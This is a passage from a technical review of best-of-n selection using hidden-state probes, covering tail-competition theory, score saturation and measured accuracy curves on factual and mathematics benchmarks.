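The correct shares add up to p = 0.30. Precision rises through the first three bins, then drops sharply in the fourth, which contains a few incorrect responses that the probe scores higher than almost all others.

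Let R_b be the share of responses in bin b or lower, so that R_1 to R_4 are 0.50, 0.80, 0.96 and 1. The highest bin that contains any of the n responses is b with probability R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n, the chance that all n fall in bin b or lower minus the chance that all fall below it. If the selector breaks ties at random, then

P_n = sum over bins of (R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n) × η_b

where R_0 = 0 and η_b is the local precision of bin b. At n = 8, the highest occupied bin is the fourth with probability 0.279, the third with probability 0.554, the second with probability 0.164 and the first with probability 0.004. Multiplying these by the local precisions and adding gives 0.61.

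The next table shows how accuracy changes as n grows. The second row merges the top two bins, so a response in bin 4 no longer ranks above one in bin 3. The merged bin holds 20% of the responses, and 75% of those are correct.

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four bins | 30% | 54% | 61% | 56% | 30% | 25% |
| Top two bins merged | 30% | 56% | 68% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
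| Pass-at-n | 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

With four bins, accuracy peaks at n = 9 and then falls, because the chance that at least one response lands in the top bin rises from 28% at n = 8 to 93% at n = 64. At n = 8, selecting with the probe closes 48% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and pass-at-n. At n = 64, it is slightly less accurate than taking a single sample. Merging the top bins prevents accuracy from falling as n grows.

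AUROC is nearly the same with four bins (0.79) as with three (0.80), and so is accuracy at n = 2 (42.1% and 42.5%). AUROC averages over all correct–wrong pairs, so the order within the top fifth of scores has little effect on it. But that order changes the accuracy approached as n grows from 75% to 25%, because this limit depends on the 4% of responses in the top bin.

Experimenters also have the least data about those responses. A set of 100 labelled responses to this question would contain about four from the top bin. If one of the four is correct, the 95% interval for the bin's precision runs from about 1% to 81%, which is compatible with either a steep decline or a continued rise. Pooling over questions gives more data but brings back the problem of mixing easy and hard questions.

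Dorner and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. For any scorer whose accuracy tends to a limit below 100%, and any finite n, there are other scorers that match its accuracy as closely as desired at every sample count up to n, but whose accuracy tends to 0% or to 100% beyond it. A concave ROC curve rules out a fall to 0% but not a rise to 100%. In one of their tests, several language models scored answers by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to a question from GSM8K. Accuracy was almost identical for all the scorers up to three samples and diverged at larger n. ROC curves estimated from 1,000 responses, which covered the top of the score range, predicted the results accurately.

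Iyengar found the same sensitivity when using a pilot of two to six software patches per task, scored by a language model, to predict the accuracy of top-score selection among up to 16 patches. The bin formula was off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple power-law fit. Replacing the observed tails of the score distribution with Gaussian ones turned a 5-point over-prediction into a 7-point under-prediction. The formula is exact under its assumptions, so the errors come from its inputs.

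### Competition between the tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) ask which score distributions make accuracy rise or fall in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Selection succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Among n responses, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong, and the highest score in each group tends to increase as the group grows. At large n, the selected response comes from the group whose highest score grows faster.

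Their main tool is extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum follows one of three known shapes after rescaling. Which one depends on whether the upper tail is thin like a Gaussian (bell-shaped) tail, heavy, or cut off at a finite maximum. For m draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the maximum is roughly

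μ + σ·√(2 ln m)

The square root √(2 ln n) is about 2.1 for ten draws, 3.0 for a hundred and 4.3 for ten thousand. It grows slowly but without limit, and it multiplies the standard deviation, so the group with the larger standard deviation will have the higher top score once n is large enough, even if its mean is lower.

Accuracy rises from n = 1 to n = 2 exactly when the within-question AUROC is above 0.5, which for Gaussian scores means that correct responses have the higher mean. Combining this condition with the one for large n gives the four phases that Yano and colleagues describe.

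| Gaussian condition | From n = 1 to n = 2 | As n grows without limit | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean higher, correct spread larger | Rises | Tends to 100% | Steady improvement |
| Wrong mean higher, correct spread larger | Falls | Tends to 100% | Decline, then recovery |
| Correct mean higher, wrong spread larger | Rises | Tends to 0% | Improvement, then decline |
| Wrong mean higher, wrong spread larger | Falls | Tends to 0% | Steady decline |

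The third row is overoptimization, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. The probe scores correct responses higher on average, so sampling a few responses improves accuracy. But its scores for wrong responses vary more, so as n grows, a wrong response eventually gets the highest score. They often found this pattern in reward model scores. Whether it is common in probes has to be tested separately.

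Local precision gives the same answer. For Gaussian scores, the log-odds that a response with score y is correct are

ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(σ_w/σ_c) + (y − μ_w)²/(2σ_w²) − (y − μ_c)²/(2σ_c²)

where the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. At high scores, the y² terms dominate. If σ_w is larger than σ_c, the last term outweighs the one before it, and the log-odds fall towards minus infinity. If the standard deviations are equal, the y² terms cancel, and precision rises steadily towards 100% as long as correct responses have the higher mean.

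To estimate where improvement turns into decline, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal:

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

n* depends exponentially on the squared ratio of the two gaps, so a small change in the difference in spread can change n* greatly. The gap between the means is 1 throughout the table.

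| σ_w − σ_c | n* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | about 259 |
| 0.2 | about 270,000 |
| 0.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

A theoretical limit of 0% may therefore have no practical meaning. With a difference of 0.2, someone who draws 1,000 responses would see no decline, and with a difference of 0.1, nobody would ever draw enough responses to see one. Small errors in the estimated standard deviations also change n* by orders of magnitude.

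Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale on which the wrong responses catch up, not as the exact best n. n* does not depend on p, although a lower p means that more of the responses are wrong. For example, if p is 0.3, correct scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, then n* is about 7. Local precision peaks at 49%, at a score of 1.8. The median top score of seven responses is about 2.1, where precision is still 48%. It takes about 225 responses for the median top score to reach 4, where precision is 20%, below the accuracy of a random draw. Precision at a score of 5 is 5%, but only about one response in 3,200 scores that high. In this model, precision at the top score therefore falls towards zero only over thousands of samples.

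When the scores of correct responses have the heavier tail, accuracy approaches 100%, but more slowly than pass-at-n approaches its limit. The gap for pass-at-n is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially. With Gaussian scores, the error after selection shrinks roughly as n^(−((σ_c/σ_w)² − 1)), ignoring factors that change more slowly. If σ_c is 1.2 times σ_w, the exponent is −0.44, so ten times as many samples reduce the error to a little over a third of its previous value, again ignoring the slower factors.

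The theory assumes that the responses are independent, the scores are continuous, and n is large enough for the maxima to have their limiting form. Yano and colleagues report that the approximation for Gaussian scores is still off by 3–4% on average at n = 32, so an n* of 7 is too small for it to be accurate. Even so, n* agreed well with the best n in their simulations. The theory also requires the mean and spread of correct and wrong scores for each question. Standard deviations from a pooled test set include the differences between easy and hard questions, which don't affect selection.

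The value of n* also depends on the scale of the probe's scores, because any increasing transformation changes their means and standard deviations but leaves accuracy unchanged. A Gaussian distribution is at best plausible for the raw score w·h + b, not for the sigmoid score, which is bounded.

The assumption that matters most is that the Gaussian shape continues indefinitely. If it does, accuracy on a question must approach 0% or 100% unless correct and wrong responses have identical score distributions, so Yano and colleagues expect a limit in between to be very rare in practice. The bin example has a limit of 25% because correct and wrong responses share the top bin in a fixed proportion. Real scores may behave like either model, and a few hundred responses per question are too few to learn much from about the tail beyond them. At the sample sizes people use, accuracy on a question can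 stay intermediate over a wide range of n, whatever its eventual limit.

### Short answers

Factual questions often have answers of a few words, and the model repeats the same ones many times. If the probe reads the hidden state of an answer given directly after the question, its score depends only on the text of the question and the answer. Every repetition of an answer such as "Hartford" then gets the same score, so the tail theory, which assumes smooth score distributions, no longer applies.

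Suppose that one of the answers the model can produce to a question has the highest score. If a single sample gives that answer with probability q, it appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Once it appears, the system returns it however many more samples it draws. As n grows, accuracy on the question therefore tends to 100% if that answer is correct and to 0% if it is wrong. Accuracy on a benchmark tends to the share of questions for which the highest-scoring answer the model can produce is correct.

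Accuracy can approach its limit slowly. In the Volvo B58 example from Gekhman and colleagues, the model answers "Volvo" about 1.2% of the time. If no other answer scores higher, top-score selection succeeds 11% of the time with ten samples and 70% with a hundred.

A rare wrong answer can make accuracy fall as n grows if it gets the highest score. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, a low-scoring wrong answer 39% of the time, and a wrong answer that scores above both 1% of the time. The system returns the correct answer unless the high-scoring error appears or all n responses are the low-scoring one, so accuracy is P_n = 0.99^n − 0.39^n. It rises from 60% at n = 1 to 94% at n = 5, then falls to 53% at n = 64 and 8% at n = 256. An experiment with ten samples per question would usually miss the high-scoring error.

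If we add a second question, on which the model produces the correct answer 1% of the time and the probe gives it the highest score, accuracy on that question is 1 − 0.99^n. The average over the two questions is (1 − 0.39^n)/2, which is within half a percentage point of 50% from n = 5 onwards. Over that range, accuracy falls from 94% towards zero on the first question and rises from 5% towards 100% on the second. A flat average is therefore no evidence that the selected answers have stopped changing.

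As n grows, majority voting settles on the answer that the model gives most often, as *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains, so a correct answer with a 1% share loses to a more common error. Top-score selection instead settles on the answer that the probe scores highest, even if it is rare. It can therefore select uncommon correct answers, but also uncommon errors that voting would reject.

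The two methods also differ when a question has several correct answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four valid answers each get 15% of responses and one invalid answer gets the other 40%. Voting by exact match therefore converges to the invalid answer, while a perfect scorer would succeed with probability 1 − 0.4^n. In the paper's experiments on causal reasoning, an invalid answer had the most votes in 226 of the 576 sets of samples that contained a valid one. Splitting the correct responses among several wordings does not hurt top-score selection in this way, as long as at least one wording scores above the errors.

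A question with a short final answer does not always belong in this category. If the model reasons before answering, the hidden state at the answer reflects the reasoning, so the same final answer can get many different scores. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) shows such a case with a reward model and 1,400 sampled solutions to one multiple-choice mathematics problem. Selection raised the success rate from 30%, but it stayed below 80% even at large n because some high-scoring solutions led to wrong options. About 175 of 500 problems had a success rate between 10% and 90% with 64 samples.

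In principle, the finite-answer argument also covers whole responses. If their length is limited, only finitely many texts exist, so if the scorer always gives the same text the same score, some text must have the highest score. But long solutions almost never repeat, so that text would take an impossibly large number of samples to appear. For such responses, the local precision near the top of the observed scores is a better guide than the final limit.

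### Two meanings of saturation

Saturation can refer to accuracy or to the probe's scores. Accuracy saturates, or plateaus, when probe-selected accuracy stops rising with n. For example, Xi and colleagues found that probe-selected accuracy on TriviaQA was 77.8% at both 16 and 32 samples, while pass-at-n rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. A plateau can occur because local precision is constant at the top of the score range, or because accuracy rises on some questions as fast as it falls on others.

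Scores saturate when the sigmoid pushes them close to 1. Raw scores of 10 and 12 become 0.99995 and 0.999994, which look the same on a plot. But the sigmoid always increases, so the response with a raw score of 12 still ranks first, and with exact arithmetic the same response is selected before and after the transformation. Crowded scores do not cause accuracy to plateau, and accuracy can level off or fall while all the scores are well below 1.

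Rounding can make sigmoid scores near 1 identical. In two common 16-bit number formats, the score rounds to exactly 1 when the raw score is above about 8.3 (half precision) or 6.2 (bfloat16). If a program stores scores to two decimal places, every response with a raw score above about 5.3 gets 1.00. As n grows, more questions have several responses tied at the maximum score, and the probe's scores no longer distinguish among those responses.

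Tied responses behave like a merged bin, so ties can raise or lower accuracy. In the four-bin example, merging the top two bins raised accuracy at n = 64 from 30% to 75% because their order was misleading. If precision keeps rising through the highest scores, the same rounding discards useful information and lowers accuracy. Ranking by w·h + b with enough numerical precision avoids accidental ties, so the measured accuracy reflects the probe's own ranking.

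The selector needs a rule for any ties that remain. Dorner and colleagues choose among tied responses at random, while Vaidya and colleagues take the earliest. With independent samples, the two rules have the same expected accuracy because a response's position in the sequence doesn't predict whether it is correct. Taking the shortest tied response may give a different expected accuracy, since length can predict correctness, and part of the measured gain would then come from length. Replacing each tied response's label with the average label of its tied group makes the best-of-k formula for a fixed pool account for random tie-breaking.

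## Measured curves on factual questions

In theory, probe-selected accuracy can rise, level off or fall as n grows. On factual questions, probes have raised measured accuracy by only a few percentage points, mostly within the first ten or so samples, and have closed less than half of the gap to the ceiling. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Two used 30 and 1,000 samples per question, and only the third, by Xi and colleagues, measured accuracy at several values of n, up to 32. What we know about the curve's shape therefore comes largely from their data.

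### Thirty samples per question

In an early test in 2024, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1 and returned the one scored highest by a linear probe on the last token of the exact answer. They had trained the probe to detect errors using one greedy response per question, so its training data never included both a correct and a wrong response to the same question. They meant the test as a diagnostic of whether the model's internal signals agree with its output, not as a way to reduce errors.

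| Model | Greedy | Single sample | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8b | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |

The probe's effect on accuracy ranges from a loss of one point to a gain of eight compared with greedy decoding, but is a much steadier gain of six to ten points for every model compared with a single sample. The difference comes from the base models (the two without "instruct" in their names, which have had no training to follow instructions). Sampling at a temperature of 1 lowers their accuracy by eight or nine points, and the probe does little more than recover that loss.

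Orgad and colleagues chose 30 samples because the ceiling for Mistral-7b-instruct seemed to flatten there. They show that ceiling in a plot, which can't be read precisely enough to calculate a recovered share.

They also grouped the questions by the pattern of the 30 responses. The next table gives the results for Mistral-7b-instruct on the groups where selection can make a difference.

| Pattern in the 30 responses | Greedy | Majority vote | Probe |
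|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at least half the time, with some errors | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| One wrong answer at least half the time, correct at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| A correct and a wrong answer about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, correct at least once | 23% | 38% | 56% |

The gains are largest where the model has no stable preference for the correct answer. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked the correct answer, Blaenavon. The paper's text attributes some of the gain to questions where the model gave many different answers and none was correct, but no selector can find a correct answer among those. The paper's tables show the gain on questions where a correct answer appears.

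The grouping accounts for part of this contrast. A question belongs to the second row only if the model usually gets it wrong, so a selector can raise accuracy a lot there but can't lower it much. The opposite holds in the first row, where the probe is ten points worse than majority voting. Overall accuracy depends on how many questions fall into each group. With the base Mistral model, the probe raised accuracy from 3% to 27% on questions where the model kept repeating one wrong answer, but lowered it from 98% to 91% on questions the model usually got right. The net effect was a loss of one point.

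### A thousand samples per question

Gekhman and colleagues sampled far more responses per question. Their questions come from EntityQuestions, which is built from Wikidata, and ask who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. The team chose these four kinds because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. Three instruction-tuned models each answered each of about 1,700 test questions 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and the pool also included the greedy answer.

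The linear probe read a hidden state computed from the question and answer together. Halving its training set of 2,000 correct–wrong pairs made little difference, so the probe probably wasn't limited by a shortage of examples.

| Model | Random answer from the pool | Greedy | Majority vote | Most probable answer | Probe | Perfect selector | Recovered share, greedy baseline | Recovered share, random baseline |
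|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.4% | 22.1% | 23.7% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 44.2% | 15% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.3% | 18.8% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 38.9% | 16% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.3% | 22.7% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 49.8% | 4% | 32% |
| Average | 13.3% | 21.2% | 22.0% | 22.3% | 23.7% | 44.3% | 11% | 34% |

With 1,000 samples, the probe raised average accuracy by 2.5 points over greedy decoding, out of a possible gain of 23.1 points. The paper describes this as a 12% improvement, relative to greedy accuracy. All three models improved significantly, even Gemma, which gained only one point.

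The recovered share triples if the baseline is a random answer from the pool. Most of that larger share does not require hidden states, because majority voting recovers 28% and choosing the most probable answer recovers 29%. The random baseline is also less certain than the greedy one, because the random answer may have been drawn from the distinct answers rather than from all 1,000 samples. In that case, true single-sample accuracy is probably higher and the recovered share lower.

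Gekhman and colleagues' selection results do not include choosing answers by the probability a model gives to "correct" when asked whether an answer is correct. This score ranked answers better than any other score based on output probabilities in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The probe did better than this score at ranking pairs of answers.

Gemma's results show how different those two tasks are. Its probe had the largest average advantage over the best output-based score in ranking pairs, 57% in relative terms compared with 14% for Llama, yet Gemma gained the least from selection. Suppose a question has one correct answer and 50 distinct wrong ones, and the probe ranks the correct answer above 49 of them. It has ranked 98% of the pairs correctly, but the system still returns a wrong answer. In a pool of 1,000 samples, any of many wrong answers could be the one that outranks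 the correct answer.

More samples would probably have changed little. On questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found. But with results at only one value of n, we can't tell whether accuracy had already peaked at a smaller one.

Grading errors may have raised the ceiling somewhat and so lowered the recovered share. A language model graded the answers, and in a human check, up to 9% of the answers it had accepted were wrong, depending on the type of question.

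### Failures to generate and failures to select

The probe chose a correct answer for about 24 of every 100 questions. For another 21, the pool contained a correct answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher. The remaining 56 had no correct answer in the pool. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) A better probe could help with the 21 but not the 56, because the model would first have to generate a correct answer.

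Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the probe would select correct answers that the model had failed to generate. Whenever the dataset's reference (gold) answer was missing from the pool, they added it and reran the selection. Every question now had at least one correct candidate, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. The probe's average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%.

Most of this gain comes from questions where the model failed to generate the reference answer. In 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Accuracy on these questions was limited by sampling rather than by the probe. In a milder case, the Volvo B58 question, the model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which had the highest probe score, but it did produce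 "Volvo", which was also correct.

The same result shows that the probe chose wrongly on 68% of the questions even when a correct answer was available.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with no correct sample | 55.8% | 61.1% | 50.2% |
| Probe accuracy, sampled answers only | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Probe accuracy, reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

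On average, the probe selected a correct answer for 53% of the questions where the model had sampled one. Where the model had sampled no correct answer, adding the reference answer led to a correct choice at most 15% of the time. So even if a better sampling method produced all the missing answers, this probe would still not select most of them.

The probe's training may also have helped it in this test. The correct training examples were all greedy answers that matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones had no such restriction. A probe could therefore learn to favour names in the form the dataset uses, which the added answers share. Adding reference answers from other questions, which would be wrong but have the same form, would show how much this matters.

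### The curve up to 32 samples

Xi and colleagues measured selection at larger n by drawing 32 responses per question from their two reasoning models and scoring each response with their probe trained on TriviaQA.

For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, single-sample accuracy was 72.9%. Between 16 and 32 samples, probe-selected accuracy stayed at its plateau of 77.8% while the ceiling kept rising, so the recovered share fell from 37% to 33%. Majority voting was slightly less accurate than the probe, at 76.8% with 16 samples and 77.1% with 32.

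With two samples, the probe was 2.4 points below the ceiling. Its within-question AUROC implies that it recovers about half of the possible gain at n = 2, which would put the probe at about 75% and the ceiling at about 78%. By this estimate, the second sample added about two points, the next 14 added two or three in total, and the last 16 added nothing.

With a separate pool of ten responses per question, the probe's accuracy for Qwen was 77.2% on TriviaQA, 31.0% on EntityQuestions, 46.3% on NQ-open and 7.6% on SimpleQA. With 32 responses, accuracy was between 0.5 points lower and 0.6 points higher. The next table gives the results at n = 32 for both models.

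| Model and dataset | Single sample | Majority vote | Probe | Ceiling | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% | 33% |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% | 27% |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 44.0% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% | 7% |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 6.6% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 24.6% | 4% |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 66.4% | 72.8% | 71.7% | 84.4% | 29% |
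| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 20.7% | 23.7% | 23.1% | 36.3% | 15% |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 37.0% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 63.1% | 14% |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 6.1% | 7.8% | 7.2% | 26.2% | 5% |

These shares are measured against single-sample accuracy, not greedy accuracy, and that baseline comes from the separate ten-sample pool. Both choices matter because the gains are small. If Qwen's greedy accuracy on TriviaQA were two points above its single-sample accuracy, the recovered share over greedy decoding would be 22% instead of 33%. On SimpleQA, Qwen gains 0.8 points, or eight more correct answers per 1,000 questions, so a small difference between the two pools could change the share considerably.

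For both models, the recovered share falls from TriviaQA to EntityQuestions to NQ-open to SimpleQA, the same order as the within-question AUROC. The probe was trained only on TriviaQA, which may explain some of the decline. The decline may also occur because many correct samples on the hardest questions are lucky guesses, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest for the correct answers that their own probe did not select. Qwen answers 6.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly with one sample but has a ceiling of 24.6% with 32. If the model is guessing, its hidden states may not distinguish the correct guess from the others.

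Changing the layer does not seem to help much. Across all 40 layers of Qwen, selection accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 77.8% on TriviaQA and from 43.1% to 47.1% on NQ-open. The choice of training data may matter more. Yudin's probe, trained on pairs of responses to the same TriviaQA question, beat majority voting by five points with four samples, while Xi and colleagues' probe, trained on single responses, beat it by less than one point with 32. The models and the probes' inputs also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

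### Hidden knowledge and realistic errors

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when a score based on its internal states ranks answers better than every score based on its output probabilities. They found this for all three models. However, in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found that a probe which works well on artificial true and false sentences does little better than chance on answers the model itself generated.

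Servedio and colleagues began by reproducing a 2023 experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose probe is a small neural network that reads the last token of a sentence. Many of the sentences came from templates, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", with a random wrong value in the false versions. The probe classified 83% of the sentences correctly at the best layer of Llama 2-7B. Servedio and colleagues then built a harder set, with false values that were plausible to the model. Accuracy at the same layer fell to 74%, or 77% if the probe was also trained on plausible errors.

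For the most realistic test, they had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. They trained the probe on questions from 13 quiz websites and tested it on a 14th, repeating this for every site. Average accuracy across the five layers they tried was 56–59% for Llama 2-7B and 55–58% for OPT-6.7B, an older open model. Tuning the classification threshold did not significantly improve accuracy, and results were similar on two other question sets.

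Keeping only questions with a success rate near one half removes most of the advantage a probe can get from recognising easy questions. This makes the test much closer to ranking answers to the same question than an ordinary pooled test is. But it measures classification rather than selection, so it doesn't give a recovered share.

If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, an accuracy of 59% at the best threshold corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.63. Xi and colleagues' probe had within-question AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637 over four datasets, so the two results are closer than they first appear. The conversion may understate how well the probe with 59% accuracy ranks answers, because a single threshold has to work for every question. Differences in average score between questions therefore cause classification errors that don't affect selection.

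The larger disagreement is with Gekhman and colleagues, whose study differs in almost every part of the design.

| | Gekhman and colleagues | Servedio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Llama 2-7B, OPT-6.7B |
| Questions | Four fixed types about people, books, products and music | General trivia |
| Answers tested | All distinct answers from 1,000 samples, plus the reference answer | Answers of at least five tokens to questions with about 50% accuracy |
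| Probe | Linear, with the layer chosen on development data | Three hidden layers, with five model layers tested |
| Measure | Correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Answers classified correctly |

The choice of answers probably explains part of the difference. A thousand samples at a temperature of 1 include many rare errors, and Gekhman and colleagues count each distinct error once, however unlikely it is. With ten samples per question, most wrong answers are ones the model gives often. Such errors are probably harder to tell from correct answers, as in the template experiment, where accuracy dropped when the false values became more plausible.

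The input to the probe may matter as well. Gekhman and colleagues' probe uses a state computed from the question and the answer. Servedio and colleagues define their dataset as answers and labels, without questions, so their models probably process each answer alone. An answer such as "It was released in 1975" can't be judged without the question. Servedio and colleagues' probe also uses the last token of the text, while Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the exact answer.

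Training seems a less likely explanation. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that had both correct and wrong answers, so their probe had the contrast that ordinary training sets lack. Testing on a new quiz website is also a fairly mild change, given that Orgad and colleagues found some transfer between different factual datasets. However, Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested on the same four types of question, and it may be easier for a probe to learn what a correct record label looks like than what a correct answer to any trivia question looks like.

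No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Running both probes on the same models and the same sampled answers, with the question included, would show whether the probe or the data is responsible. The two studies conflict less about selection than their conclusions suggest, because hidden knowledge requires only that the probe rank answers better than the model's output probabilities do. A probe can do that and still rank a wrong answer first on nearly half of the questions where the model has sampled a correct one.

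## Measured curves on mathematics and other reasoning

Choosing responses by probe score improves accuracy more on mathematics problems than on factual questions. The gain over a single sample is often more than ten points, and in most experiments accuracy still rises slightly between 16 and 64 samples. How much of the possible gain the probes recover is harder to estimate, because the most detailed curves don't show the highest accuracy that selection could reach. Some of the scorers are much larger than an ordinary probe, though all take hidden states as input.

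### A plain probe from one to 64 samples

The best curve for an ordinary probe comes from a baseline in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a verifier that processes all the candidate responses to a problem together, and compares it with a probe that scores each response alone. The probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and about 1.6 million weights. After the model finishes reasoning, a short prompt makes it write its final answer in a box. The probe then reads the model's last-layer hidden state at the last token of that answer.

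The responses came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, sampled at temperature 1 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Kim and colleagues trained the probe on 224 problems with 64 responses each; doubling the number of problems did not improve its predictions. For testing, they sampled 64 responses to each of 448 problems per benchmark (134 for AMC12). AMC12 and AIME are American school competitions, while OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain olympiad-level problems.

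| Benchmark | Single sample | Probe, n = 4 | Probe, n = 16 | Probe, n = 64 | Majority vote, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 74.3% | 73.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| AMC12 | 39.7% | 48.6% | 52.0% | 52.7% | 44.0% |
| AIME | 27.5% | 37.7% | 44.7% | 49.0% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3% | 28.9% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 27.9% |

Averaged over the five benchmarks, accuracy rises by 6.9 points from one sample to four, by 3.6 from four to 16, and by 1.6 from 16 to 64. Each fourfold increase in sampling adds about half as much as the one before. The curve ends at 64 samples, so it doesn't show whether this pattern continues. If it did, all further samples together would add less than two points.

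AIME accounts for much of the gain between 16 and 64 samples. Its accuracy rises by 4.3 points (19 problems), while MATH, OlympiadBench and AMC12 each gain less than one point, which on AMC12 is a single problem. The values at n = 64 are also the noisiest on the curve, because they use the whole pool of 64 responses at once. Kim and colleagues computed their margins by repeating the training with five random seeds on the same responses, so the margins don't include this noise.

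Majority voting levels off earlier than probe selection, gaining only 0.4 points on average between 16 and 64 samples. On AMC12, AIME and Omni-MATH, the probe is more accurate with four samples than voting is with 64. The probe is also about as accurate as a process reward model, a 7-billion-parameter language model that grades reasoning steps from their text. With 64 samples, the reward model's accuracy ranges from 2.1 points below the probe's to 2.5 points above it, depending on the benchmark.

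Kim and colleagues also trained a larger scorer, a full transformer layer on the hidden states of the answer's tokens, which again scored each response alone. With 64 samples, it was less accurate than the probe on all five benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy fell from 49.0% at 16 samples to 46.3% at 64, while the probe's rose slightly. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the scorer as well as on the problems.

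The study doesn't report pass-at-n, so readers can't calculate the recovered share. The probe's pooled AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 can't be used instead, because most of the pairs behind it compare responses to different problems. Results for three other models are also hard to interpret, because they include accuracy at n = 64 but no single-sample baseline. One of these results suggests that choosing the top-scored response may work poorly for weak models. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH, this method was correct on 23.9% of problems, compared with 33.8% for summing the probe's scores for each distinct answer and choosing the answer with the highest total.

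### Distance from past successes

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores responses without training any weights. It compares the model's internal activity during a response with its activity during earlier responses whose correctness is known.

CLUE records the hidden states of every layer at the markers that open and close the model's reasoning. It subtracts the opening states from the closing ones to get the activation delta, a table with one row per layer that describes how the reasoning changed the model's internal state. It then averages the deltas of many correct solutions to get the success centroid, and those of many wrong solutions to get the failure centroid.

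For a new response, CLUE measures the Euclidean distance between its delta and a centroid in each layer, and averages over the layers:

distance to success = (1/L) × sum over layers l of ‖Δ_l − S_l‖

Here L is the number of layers, Δ_l is the delta in layer l, and S_l is the success centroid in that layer. CLUE classifies a response as correct or wrong according to which centroid is nearer. It ranks several responses only by their distance to the success centroid, with the nearest first.

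Ignoring the failure centroid when ranking responses can change which one is selected. Suppose a single layer has two dimensions, with the success centroid at (2, 1) and the failure centroid at (0, 3). A response with delta (1, 1) is 1.0 from success and 2.2 from failure, and a response with delta (4, 1) is 2.0 from success and 4.5 from failure. CLUE classifies both as correct and ranks (1, 1) first. A linear probe pointing from the failure centroid towards the success centroid would rank (4, 1) first, because its score keeps increasing in that direction. CLUE instead ranks responses lower the further they are from the success centroid, even if they are further still from the failure centroid.

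The subtraction can also change the order of CLUE's scores for one question, because CLUE uses distances and the subtraction moves the point from which it measures the closing states. Like centring, it would leave the order of a linear probe's scores for one question unchanged.

Liang and colleagues built the centroids from 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong solutions per model to AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and the harder part of MATH. They then sampled 64 responses to each question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The recovered share in the next table uses single-sample accuracy as the baseline.

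| Model and dataset | Single sample | Majority vote | CLUE's top choice | Pass-at-64 | Recovered share |
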